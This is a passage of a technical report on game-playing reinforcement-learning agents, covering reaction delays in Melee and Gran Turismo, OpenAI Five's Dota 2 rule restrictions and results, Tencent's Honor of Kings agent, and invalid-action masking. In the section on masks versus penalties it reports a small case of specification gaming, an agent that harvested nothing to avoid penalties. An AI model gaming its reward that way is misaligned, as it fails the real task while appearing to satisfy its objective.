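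A delay makes play harder because the agent must choose each action without observing the situation in which it will take effect. In Melee, a character is in one of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and the right move depends on the state. An action that suits a standing character may be useless if the character has been hit in the meantime. The agent can include the queue of pending actions in its description of the situation, but this multiplies the number of possible situations by |A|^d, where |A| is the number of available actions and d is the delay in steps. With ten actions and a delay of six steps, the number of possible situations grows by a factor of a million.

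### Predicting the present

People also react with a delay, which they partly overcome by anticipating. A tennis player who reacts in 250 milliseconds can still return a serve because the brain extrapolates the ball's path. Firoiu and colleagues point to the flash-lag effect, an illusion in which people see a moving object further along its path than it really is.

They gave their agents a similar ability. A second neural network, P, learned to predict the next state of the game from the current state and an action. Starting from the latest observed state s_t, the agent applied P repeatedly to the actions waiting in its queue:

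ŝ₀ = s_t
ŝ_(i+1) = P(ŝ_i, a_(t−d+i))

After d rounds, ŝ_d is an estimate of the state in which the agent's next action will take effect, and the policy chooses an action for that state. The network learns by comparing each prediction with what later happened in the game.

A constant delay suits this method because the agent always has to look the same number of steps ahead. It already knows its own actions over those steps, so it only has to estimate how the game and the opponent will respond. Firoiu and colleagues expect an unpredictable delay to be much harder to handle.

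Agents that used prediction did slightly worse against the built-in opponent. That opponent is easy to exploit, and the extra network slowed training. But when agents with a delay of four steps trained against each other, those that predicted all four steps beat those that predicted two or none by a wide margin.

The last test was against Professor Pro, ranked first in the UK and 41st in the world. The agents acted on every second frame. The reaction times in the table equal the length of the queue plus half a frame for the average wait.

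| Delay in agent steps | Average reaction time | Steps predicted | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 208 ms | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 208 ms | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 242 ms | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The agents with prediction won five of their 15 games, and the agent without it won none of six. The sample is small, and an agent with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would lose six in a row about 9% of the time. The training matches between agents are better evidence that prediction helps.

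Melee is also the clearest case in which agents owed much of their success to reflexes. Agents trained with similar methods that reacted in 33 milliseconds had beaten professionals, but with human reaction times, even the improved agents lost most of their games to a player outside the world's top 40. Firoiu and colleagues trained their agents for only days and thought that more work could make them superhuman.

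Prediction can undo a delay only for events that follow from what the agent already knows, such as its own character's momentum. The agent can't predict an opponent's free choice this way, and the network P did not model the opponent separately. So a delay mostly slows an agent's response to surprises. The same probably holds for OpenAI Five, which trained with its delay in place and had a network with memory, so it could learn to allow for the four frames before each action took effect. AlphaStar could not learn to allow for its 110-millisecond delay, because it trained without it.

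### Racing with slower reactions

Gran Turismo Sophy, the Sony agent mentioned in the previous section that beat top human drivers with the help of track data, could act only ten times a second. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that they tried rates from 5 to 60 and found no substantial gain above ten.

One of the journal's referees objected that the agent's decision frequency did not address reaction time, writing in the published *Peer Review File* that "Frequency in decisions is not the same as latency". The referee asked how the agent would perform with a delay of 250 milliseconds. Another referee, J. Christian Gerdes, who researches automated race cars, made a similar point. He added that even fast people need around 300 milliseconds to react and must read the state of the car from sights, sounds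 and vibrations, while Sophy received it directly.

The objection was justified, because Sophy's total delay averaged close to OpenAI Five's original 80 milliseconds. Communication and computation took 23 to 30 milliseconds, and Sophy acted every 100 milliseconds, which added an average delay of about 50 milliseconds.

Sony's researchers responded by retraining Sophy with artificial delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still set superhuman lap times. This is the most direct evidence from any of these games that an agent can beat the best people without faster reactions, but it applies only to laps driven without other cars. The track does not change, and Sophy had a map of roughly the next six seconds of road, so it could predict almost everything it had to respond to and was ideally placed to offset a delay.

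Racing against other cars is less predictable, and Sophy never raced people with a delay added to its reactions. In their reply to the referees, Sony's researchers admitted that they did not know how to measure precisely how reaction time affects racing. They argued that human opponents offset any advantage Sophy gained from having no human delays, because they could control their cars smoothly at 60 inputs a second while Sophy had only ten.

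The races show that quick reactions and a fast lap were not enough to win. On 2 July 2021, Sophy beat the lap times of three of the world's top drivers by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. On the same day, a team of four Sophy cars lost to four leading Japanese drivers by 86 points to 70. Sony then enlarged the network and improved the training, including the mix of opponents, and Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. The agent already had fast reflexes in July, so they don't explain the turnaround. The improved version still had tactical faults, such as overtaking at the first opportunity on a straight and leaving its opponent enough room to pass it again.

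Gerdes suggested a good way to separate overtaking skill from raw speed by racing people against earlier versions of Sophy whose lap times matched theirs. Any advantage in passing would then have to come from tactics or reactions.

### Capture the Flag with human aim

In Capture the Flag, the agents reacted faster than people and aimed better, hitting their target on 80% of attempts, compared with 48% for people. The agents played from the screen image and sent gamepad-like commands, so these advantages did not come from privileged game data. People did better at long range, possibly because they saw the game at a higher resolution. They made 17% of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

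Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much accuracy mattered by reducing the agents' accuracy to about human level. The agents won fewer games but still more than the human players did. The researchers did not retrain the agents, so they kept playing as if their aim were good. Retraining might have taught them to avoid some fights and recover part of the loss. Human-level aim alone would therefore probably lower the win rate of an agent trained with it by less than the experiment suggests.

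The handicap did not slow the agents' faster reactions, so the result shows that accuracy alone did not explain their wins, but reflexes still might. Other findings suggest skill beyond quick tagging. On maps new to both, teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Two professional games testers practised for twelve hours against the same pair of agents and still won only a quarter of their games. The agents had learned to defend their base and to wait in the enemy's base for a flag to reappear, tactics that depend more on position than on speed.

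No comparable handicap test supports OpenAI's claim about teamwork and reflexes. OpenAI Five beat the world champions with an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds, so it did not need the 80-millisecond reactions of its first version. But it may have been much quicker than its opponents during fights. Two or three more agent steps of delay would have raised its average reaction time to between 480 and 620 milliseconds, a range that includes the human time measured in Capture the Flag. If OpenAI Five had trained under that delay and still beaten professionals, the case for teamwork would be much stronger.

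## Restricted heroes, items and couriers in Dota 2

In June 2018, OpenAI Five played only a small part of Dota 2. Over the next ten months, while also slowing the agent's reactions, OpenAI added heroes, items and rules, and the version that played OG had far fewer restrictions. Unlike the reaction delay, these restrictions applied to both teams.

### The rules from June 2018 to April 2019

In OpenAI Five's first matches, both teams used the same five heroes: Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. Neither team could turn invisible, place wards (items that let a team see part of the map) or fight Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that leaves valuable rewards to whoever kills it. Six items were banned, as was anything that summoned extra units or created illusions, which are copies of a hero.

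OpenAI acknowledged at the time that wards and Roshan were central to professional play. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* (2018) explains that a team needs wards to see when its opponents are attacking Roshan. In July 2018 OpenAI lifted both bans, allowed invisibility and raised the number of heroes to 18. The next month it tested the new version in the Benchmark, a public match in San Francisco.

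| Rule | June 2018 | Benchmark, 5 August 2018 | The International, 22–23 August 2018 | Match against OG, 13 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes in the pool | 5 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Choice of heroes | Same five for both teams | Teams draft; the audience picks OpenAI Five's heroes in game 3 | Line-ups fixed in advance | Teams draft |
| Couriers | Five per team, invulnerable | Five per team, invulnerable | One per team, mortal | One per team, mortal |
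| Wards, Roshan, invisibility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bottle and Divine Rapier (two items) | No | No | Not yet usable by the agent | Yes |
| Items for controlling several units | No | No | No | No |

Sources disagree about Bottle, a healing item. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* lists it among the items newly allowed at The International, the game's annual championship, but Berner and colleagues date the agent's use of it to 12 October 2018. They date its use of Divine Rapier to 28 November. The hero pool shrank from 18 to 17 because a new version of Dota 2 had changed Lich's abilities.

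### Why parts of the game were missing

OpenAI left out parts of Dota 2 mainly to save engineering work, not to make the matches fairer. It banned four items that let a player control several units: Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon.

Hand-written scripts bought items, controlled the courier, chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and decided which items each hero kept ready for use. The scripts bought from a fixed list for each hero. During training, the program varied these lists at random so that the agent would face opponents with unusual equipment. It chose replacements from the items people usually buy for each hero, which was the system's only use of data from human games.

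Replacing a script with a learned decision could make the agent worse. Dota 2 lets a dead player pay gold to return to the game at once, which players call buyback. When OpenAI first let the network make this decision, it did worse than the script. The agent then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everybody misused buyback. OpenAI solved the problem by introducing the change in a few training games, slowly extending it to all of them, and scaling it back whenever the agent's rating fell. In other cases the agent quickly learned never to use a new action, and so never found the rare situations in which it helped.

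Divine Rapier is a powerful weapon that a hero drops on death, and either team can pick it up. When OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules, its results against reference opponents got worse as it began to use the Rapier. OpenAI then repeated the run without the item, and the agent kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that an expensive item that changes hands made the rewards too erratic to learn from.

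### Five invulnerable couriers

In OpenAI Five's matches up to the Benchmark, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. In ordinary games at the time, a team shared one courier and could lose it, along with the items it carried, to an enemy attack.

Couriers that could not be killed made excellent scouts and could stand in front of heroes to absorb attacks. OpenAI therefore had to add a further rule against using them in these ways.

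That rule did not change the couriers' larger effect, which OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes. The couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so OpenAI Five's heroes could keep attacking towards the enemy base. In a normal game, a badly wounded hero has to abandon the attack to recover. The constant healing led to what OpenAI calls the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle". The agent learned this style through self-play because it worked in the version of the game that OpenAI had built.

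The human players at the Benchmark had the same couriers, but the rule still favored the agent. The humans had learned when to attack and when to go home from years of ordinary Dota, while the agent had trained only on games in which players rarely needed to go home to heal.

Many viewers felt that they were not watching real Dota, so OpenAI switched to a single mortal courier. It said the change would make games more exciting, though it expected performance to drop temporarily. The switch came on 17 or 18 August 2018, days before the first match at The International. By then the agent had accumulated about 10,000 years of play in a month and a half. At that rate, six days added about 1,300 years, roughly an eighth of the total.

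A script still controlled the new courier, but the network could help protect it. The final reward function encouraged this by deducting two points from each hero on the team when the courier died, compared with one point for a hero's own death.

### Did the courier cost OpenAI Five its matches?

OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International. Its record in the major matches that Berner and colleagues list is as follows.

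| Date | Opponent | Couriers per team | Won–lost | Length of games, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | Internal team and audience team | 5 | 4–0 | 15 to 32 |
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team, mostly former professionals | 5 | 2–1 | Wins 22 and 25, loss 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 5 | 1–2 | Win 17, losses 39 and 49 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 1 | 0–1 | 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Team of Chinese stars | 1 | 0–1 | 46 |
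| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 1 | 3–0 | 32 to 49 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 1 | 4–0 | 24 to 28 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 1 | 3–0 | 17 to 32 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 1 | 2–0 | 21 and 38 |

OpenAI did not believe that the courier was responsible for the two losses at The International. It blamed insufficient training, bugs and the remaining scripts. The games against Team Secret on 9 August support this view, because OpenAI Five lost two of the three while it still had its five couriers. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described Secret as the fourth-ranked team on the professional circuit at the time, wrote that Secret had "crushed" the agent and had lost the first game while adjusting to its style.

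Much else had changed since the Benchmark. The opponents were far stronger. OpenAI says that a third party supplied the line-ups, but The Register reports that OpenAI's engineers and the human team agreed on them. In both accounts, the agent did not draft. OpenAI had moved to a new version of Dota 2 on 17 August and removed the "cheating" observations a day later. In the last few days, its staff changed the learning rate (how far each training update moves the network) in the hope of a late improvement. Berner and colleagues include these learning-rate changes among their bloopers.

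OpenAI reports that OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. The Register reported that it was dominating fights and collecting more gold a third of the way into the game against paiN, but that its heroes also lingered outside Roshan's lair and cast powerful spells with few enemies nearby. A second courier would not obviously have prevented these errors of judgment.

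OpenAI Five's seven wins with five couriers took 22 minutes on average, and its 12 wins with one courier took 31. This suggests that the couriers shaped how the agent won. The early opponents were also weaker, which shortens games, so the couriers can't account for the whole difference.

Within six weeks OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium twice with one courier and the line-ups from The International. It had trained further by then, so these wins show that it could learn to play with one courier, but not that it had learned to by August. OpenAI published no direct test, which would have matched the agents from before and after the switch to one courier against each other under both sets of rules. The extra couriers probably made the Benchmark result look better than it was, but OpenAI Five would probably have done badly at The International even with them.

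### What a small pool does to the draft

Before a professional match, the two teams take turns choosing heroes. This is the draft, and it calls for a great deal of knowledge, because a hero's value depends on the other nine. With a pool of 17, the number of ways to form two teams of five is

C(17,5) × C(12,5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. That is few enough for a computer to examine them all. OpenAI's network had an output that estimated its chance of winning, so OpenAI read off this estimate at the start of a game for every possible match-up. A program then searched the table at each turn for the hero that left the best outcome against the opponents' strongest replies.

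The same calculation for all 117 heroes gives about 2.2 × 10^16 match-ups, some 4.6 billion times as many, which is too many for the method to work. Restricting the pool therefore simplified the draft as well as the fighting, because OpenAI Five could look up its picks while the human team still had to rely on judgment.

OpenAI (2018) reported how much the draft could affect the network's estimated chance of winning in its Benchmark games. After the draft for the first game, the estimate was 95%, though human observers thought the match-up about even. In the second game it was 76%, and the agent won both. In the third, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the agent. The estimate started at 2.9% and reached 17% at one point, but the agent lost. These estimates came from self-play, so strictly they describe the agent's chances against itself, but they favoured the eventual winner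 in all three games.

In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. This was a useful advantage, but OG could still win, and its last two picks were the best available according to the agent's estimates.

The small pool also affects human players. They have fewer match-ups to think about, but their knowledge of 100 missing heroes is useless, and the best strategies in the reduced game may differ from those they practise. The agent had played only the 17-hero game. A commenter in a forum discussion of the OG match pointed out that professionals had little reason to study it, since the tournaments that paid them used the full game.

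OpenAI Five tended to group its heroes and force its way through the enemy's defences. Teams usually counter this by split-pushing, in which fast-moving heroes go round the group and attack undefended buildings elsewhere. Another commenter said that the heroes who do this best were not in the pool. That is a serious objection if true, though the public games described below show that split-pushing was possible with the heroes available.

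### Training with more heroes

OpenAI tried to enlarge the hero pool after The International. According to OpenAI (2019), training had slowed very little when the pool grew from 5 heroes to 18, and it expected the same when adding more. It spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. Its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of Dota players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI listed several possible causes of the slow progress, including a network that was too small and poor matchmaking. It also noted how hard it is to learn a new hero when everyone else has mastered theirs.

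Appendix P of the paper by Berner and colleagues reports a more controlled experiment. They trained separate agents from the beginning with pools of different sizes, up to 80 heroes, drawing both teams at random for each game. They then compared how quickly the agents reached given levels of TrueSkill, a rating calculated from games against reference agents. Their measure was

speedup = (network versions the 17-hero agent needed) / (network versions the other agent needed)

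With 80 heroes, the speedup was about 0.8. Berner and colleagues conclude that an agent with the larger pool could reach a similar high level with about 20% more training. By their formula, a speedup of 0.8 means 25% more versions (1/0.8 = 1.25), though the difference hardly matters at this precision.

The result is encouraging but limited. The researchers observed only early training, and they warn that the slowdown might become worse later, when the 25-hero attempt ran into difficulty. They also tested every agent in games with the same five heroes. This was meant to make the comparison fair, and it even put agents trained on many heroes at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show how well the 80-hero agent played the other 75, some of which may be much harder to learn. The five-hero agent did very badly for its first 4,000 versions, probably because its training run was unstable, so small differences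 between settings are unreliable with only one run each.

Late training might be the harder part because the number of possible match-ups grows so quickly with the hero pool. OpenAI put the agent's total experience at 45,000 years, or roughly 500 million games of 45 minutes. Spread evenly, that is about 100 games for each match-up in a 17-hero pool. A pool of 25 has 824 million match-ups, more than the number of games, so the agent would have to infer how a line-up plays from similar ones. That may be enough to beat weak opponents but not professionals, who exploit the details of particular combinations.

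### Tencent's 40 heroes

Tencent worked on expanding the hero pool in Honor of Kings, a five-against-five mobile game in the same genre as Dota 2, multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents an agent that plays 40 heroes, which gives 213,610,453,056 possible match-ups. Its developers call the 17-hero limit the main weakness of OpenAI Five. They say that OpenAI's attempt to train with 25 heroes was unacceptably slow and degraded performance, a harsher description than OpenAI's own.

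They argue that throwing random line-ups at an untrained agent is the mistake, and they trained theirs in stages:

1. They split the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. Each group formed two balanced teams, chosen from records of human games so that each side won close to half the time. A separate, smaller network learned each of these fixed match-ups through self-play.
2. They trained one larger network to reproduce the decisions of the four smaller ones, a technique called distillation.
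3. The combined network continued with self-play on line-ups drawn at random from all 40 heroes.

A full table of match-ups was infeasible, so for the draft Tencent trained a small network to predict the winner from the ten heroes alone, using results from self-play. A tree search then used these predictions to choose each hero, exploring promising sequences of picks in more depth than the others.

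The agent won 40 of 42 matches (95.2%) against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against players of the game's highest rank. The second figure is more informative about performance against strong players than OpenAI Five's public record, because those Dota games were open to players of any level.

Tencent's agent did not yet play the "full" games in the title, however. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) counts 113 heroes in the complete Honor of Kings, so the agent handled about a third of them, while OpenAI Five handled 15% of Dota 2's. Tencent's result is good evidence that an agent can beat professionals in this genre with more than twice as many heroes as OpenAI used. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI Five would have performed with 40 heroes, because the game and the training method both differed.

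### OG and the public

OG had won The International in 2018, but Irpan noted that it was only 11th in one ranking of professional teams when it played OpenAI Five the following April. OpenAI had announced that the rules would be similar to those at The International, so the restrictions were no surprise. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG picked a line-up aimed at the agent's supposed weaknesses. The teams were level early on, but the agent came out ahead in fights once it began seeking them.

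OpenAI attributes the improvement since August to eight times as much training computation. It reports that the new version won 99.9% of games against the one from The International, but notes that they played on a version of Dota 2 that only the newer agent had trained on. The two games against OG are a small sample, but OpenAI Five had also won its previous ten major matches against professional teams. Irpan reports that OG's captain, N0tail, expected to win at least one of five more games, and to win very reliably after 50.

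The public could play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019 in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Of the wins, 3,140 were games that the human side abandoned, some of them right after the draft. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people usually left when they were losing, though a few probably left because of technical problems or for other reasons. Excluding all the abandoned games lowers the win rate from 99.4% to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117 games).

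A more important limit is that most opponents had little practice against the agent. The 3,193 teams played just over two games each on average, compared with N0tail's 50. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives a win rate of 24% for teams that won at least once. The agent could not adapt to its opponents either, because OpenAI had switched off its learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains. All the games used the restricted rules, so they did not test the agent with the other 100 heroes.

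### How the winning teams did it

It took 459 games for anyone to beat the agent. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, did so first, in a 45-minute game. One team later won ten games in a row, nearly a quarter of all the human wins, and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes its method.

The team split-pushed, spreading its players across the map's three lanes, the paths that creeps follow between the bases, and avoiding large fights. The players killed the agent's creeps before they got near the team's base. Dota 2 protects buildings from heroes who arrive without creeps, so the agent's heroes could not easily break through. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and leave. Once the agent's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items that do extra damage to buildings, and the agent was slow to defend.

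Early in training, OpenAI Five's agents tended to move as a group of five down a single lane. Berner and colleagues write that the agents fell far behind when opponents avoided fights, and either won in under 20 minutes or lost slowly. OpenAI tried assigning heroes to lanes and penalizing them for leaving, but a later ablation showed little benefit. At The International, The Wire's *Dota Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* reported that the heroes seemed reluctant to split up. The final agent moved its heroes around the map more than human players do and could fall back on gathering resources. Its public losses suggest that a patient opponent could still draw its heroes apart.

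The same strategy beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, and the agent could not learn from its losses. That is close to a reliable exploit for players good enough to carry it out. But the strategy demanded skill and discipline from all five players, so it was fair for Brockman to take comfort that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that defeats hand-written bots.

He also called the scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but treated invisibility as something the agent could still learn to handle. The two problems may be connected, because players usually counter invisible heroes by buying items that reveal them, and OpenAI Five's purchases followed fixed rules. The script restocked certain consumable items as the agent used them and stopped buying them after a certain point in the game. If those included the items that reveal invisible heroes, better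 learning could have improved how the agent used its items without changing which ones it bought.

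## Invalid-action masking

OpenAI's scripts made some of OpenAI Five's decisions. For the decisions left to the network, invalid-action masks ruled out commands that were unavailable at that moment. Developers commonly use such masks when an agent has to learn a game with many commands.

### Two very large action spaces

A Dota 2 player gives a command by choosing something to do and, usually, a unit or a place to do it to. OpenAI Five's actions have the same structure. Berner and colleagues describe a primary action, such as moving, attacking or using a particular spell, and three parameters that complete it. The delay is one of four frames on which to act, the setting that the agent never learned to use. The unit selection is one of the 189 units that the agent can observe. The offset is a point on a 9 × 9 grid, centred on the hero or on the selected unit. The format has room for 30 primary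 actions, so the number of combinations is

30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080

The network scores the primary actions and each parameter separately rather than every combination, so it outputs a few hundred numbers. The program then ignores the parameters that the chosen action does not need.

| What the action targets | Example | Parameters it uses | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Switching the Power Treads item | Delay | 4 |
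| A point | Moving | Delay, offset | 324 |
| A unit | Attacking | Delay, unit | 756 |
| A point near a unit | Sniper's Shrapnel spell | Delay, unit, offset | 61,236 |
| A teleport destination | Town Portal Scroll | Delay, unit, offset | 61,236 |
| A place for a ward | Observer Ward | Delay, offset | 324 |

Teleporting and placing wards have their own outputs. When a single output chose the unit for every action, it learned to aim spells in fights very well, but heroes teleport so rarely that training on other actions would have outweighed what it learned from teleporting.

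Before each choice, simple filters check which primary actions are available. They test, for example, whether a spell has recharged and whether there is a valid target nearby. In the two games against OG, an average of 8.1 primary actions passed the filters. Counting their parameters, heroes had between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions on average, or 0.4% to 4.4% of the full space. The range is wide because heroes have different spells and items. One available spell like Shrapnel adds up to 61,236 combinations, and an attack adds at most 756. (OpenAI's smaller figures from 2018 described an earlier version of the agent.)

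AlphaStar's action space is far larger, at about 10^26 choices per step according to Vinyals and colleagues. Each action specifies one of several hundred action types, the units that will carry it out, a target, whether to queue the order behind earlier ones, whether to repeat it, and how long to wait before the next observation. The target can be a unit or one of 65,536 points on the map. Most of the 10^26 comes from the choice of units, because an agent that can select any subset of 60 units has about 10^18 options.

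AlphaStar also avoids scoring every combination. It picks the parts of an action one after another, and each pick depends on the earlier ones. The probability of a complete action is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

π(a) = π(type) × π(delay | type) × π(units | type, delay) × …

Most of these combinations are unavailable at any given moment. An agent that starts from random play would spend nearly all of its early games issuing commands that the game ignores, and would learn little from them except that they are invalid.

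### From scores to probabilities

Huang and Ontañón (2020) describe the masking procedure in detail in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They point out that earlier work, including OpenAI's on Dota 2 and DeepMind's 2017 work on StarCraft II, usually gave masking only a few sentences.

1. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for every action.
2. The program replaces the logit of each invalid action with a very large negative number M, such as −100,000,000.
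3. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.
4. The agent draws its action from these probabilities.

For logits l_1 to l_n, the softmax function gives action i the probability

π(i) = e^(l_i) / Σ_j e^(l_j)

Since e^−100,000,000 is effectively zero, the agent never selects an invalid action, and the valid actions share all the probability.

Suppose that there are three actions, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and that A is invalid.

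| Action | Logit | e^logit | Probability without a mask | Probability with A masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

Without a mask, the denominator is 7.389 + 2.718 + 1 = 11.107. With A masked, it is 3.718, so B's probability becomes 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731. B is 2.718 times as likely as C in both columns, so masking A doesn't change their relative probabilities.

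A program can get the same result by scoring only the valid actions. OpenAI's (2018) diagram of the OpenAI Five network shows this approach. The network takes a list of the available actions, represents each as a vector, scores each vector by comparing it with the network's own output, and applies softmax to the scores. Replacing the logits of invalid actions is convenient when a program handles many situations at once, because every list of logits keeps the same length.

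### What the agent learns from a masked choice

Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that trained both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, make an action more likely if good results followed it. After the agent takes action a in state s, the algorithm moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

G · ∇_θ log π(a | s)

Here G is the return, the sum of the rewards received after the action, with later rewards usually counting for less. The gradient ∇_θ log π(a | s) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises log π(a | s) fastest.

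To find the effect on the logits, take the logarithm of the softmax formula:

log π(a) = l_a − log Σ_j e^(l_j)

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂ log π(a) / ∂l_i = 1 − π(i) if i is the chosen action, and −π(i) otherwise

Suppose the agent chooses B. Without a mask, the gradient with respect to the logits of A, B and C is (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090). If the return is positive, the update raises B's logit and lowers the other two, A's the most.

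With A masked, the logarithm becomes

log π′(B) = l_B − log(e^M + e^(l_B) + e^(l_C))

The program replaced A's logit, l_A, with the constant M, so the derivative with respect to l_A is exactly zero. The derivative for B is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269 and the derivative for C is −0.269, so the gradient is (0, 0.269, −0.269). The agent learns to prefer B to C in this situation, with no direct effect on its score for A.

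(In the formula that Huang and Ontañón print, the "otherwise" case contains the chosen action's probability instead of action i's. Their own example has four actions with equal logits, so the slip changes nothing there, but it would give wrong values here.)

The zero gradient applies only to the logit. The network uses the same parameters to compute all its logits in all situations, so an update that raises B's logit will usually also shift A's slightly, and not necessarily in the right direction.

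### Why the update remains valid

Policy gradient theory assumes that the probabilities the agent acts on are a differentiable function of the network's parameters. A mask comes from separate code that inspects the game, so the theory may not apply when actions are masked.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the update computed with invalid-action masking is the true policy gradient of the masked policy π′, which the agent uses to play the game. In any given state, the mask leaves each valid action's logit unchanged and replaces each invalid action's logit with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so π′, the softmax of the resulting logits, is differentiable in the policy parameters θ, as the policy gradient theorem requires.

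The proof holds only if the algorithm uses the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to compute the update. It does not cover how much masking helps, which Huang and Ontañón tested separately.

### Masks against penalties

The usual alternative to a mask is a penalty. The agent may try any command, but invalid ones reduce its reward, so it learns to avoid them.

Huang and Ontañón compared the two in μRTS, a minimal real-time strategy game played on a grid. The agent had one base and one worker and earned a point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back. A game lasted at most 200 steps. An action had eight parts, including the square of the unit to command and the square of the unit to attack. On a 24 × 24 map these parts combine into about three billion actions.

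Only two squares normally held something the agent could command, its base and its worker. A random guess would find one of them 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and about 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map. The researchers could thus make the problem harder by enlarging the map, without changing the task.

They trained each kind of agent four times for 500,000 steps and counted the task as solved once the average score over ten games passed 40. The mask covered only the unit to command and the unit to attack, so even masked agents could issue some invalid commands. The table gives average scores at the end of training. The penalty column shows the best result from four settings, which deducted 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid command.

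| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask in play but not in the update | Mask in training, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Penalizing invalid actions worked on the smallest map and failed on all the others. Masked agents solved every map, needing 9% of the training time on the smallest and 18% on the largest. Huang and Ontañón call this share roughly constant, since it only doubled while the number of squares grew 36-fold.

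The size of the penalty for invalid actions was hard to set. With no penalty, the agent on the largest map chose a square with no usable unit about 198 times in a 200-step game. With a penalty of one point, the agent on the smallest map issued no invalid commands but also harvested nothing, apparently because doing very little was the safest way to avoid penalties. Masking avoids this small case of specification gaming because the reward doesn't depend on whether actions are valid.

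Huang and Ontañón attribute the failure of penalties mainly to exploration, since the agents struggled to find even their first reward. This explanation fits the 10 × 10 map, where penalized agents took between 1.6% and 3.4% of training to earn a first point and masked agents took 0.05%. It fits the 16 × 16 map less well, because penalized agents there earned a first point after about 2,000 of 500,000 steps but still averaged one point or less at the end. They seem to have had as much trouble repeating a success as finding it, perhaps because the network learns very little from one reward among thousands of useless commands.

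### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training and let the agents play on, to test whether they had learned the rules.

The agents still harvested resources but much less efficiently, and they issued more invalid commands as the maps grew. On the 16 × 16 map, they tried to command an invalid square about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Masked logits had received no gradient updates of their own, so the agents never learned that those squares were bad choices. They had learned to score the base and the worker highly in the right circumstances, which was enough to find them some of the time.

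Even so, on the three larger maps, these agents did far better without their mask than penalized agents did. On the smallest map, the best penalty setting beat them 40 to 33.5. Penalties might therefore be the better way to train an agent that must eventually play without a mask, as long as its list of commands is short.

The game-playing agents in this report never had to act without the mask they trained with, because developers can supply the same mask in a match. But the agents then depend on the mask being correct. If a rule changes and nobody updates the mask, the agent may lose access to a legal move or try an illegal one that it has never learned to avoid.

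### Masking only during play

Huang and Ontañón also tested a mistake that is easy to make when programming, which they call naive masking. The program draws actions from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones.

In the example with three actions, the naive update after choosing B is (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090), the same as if there had been no mask. Suppose that B and C both earn a return of 1, so the agent has nothing to learn about which is better. Averaged over the agent's choices, the correct updates cancel out:

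0.731 × (0, 0.269, −0.269) + 0.269 × (0, −0.731, 0.731) = (0, 0, 0)

The naive updates average (−0.665, 0.486, 0.179). They keep pushing the network to change in a situation where every available choice is equally good.

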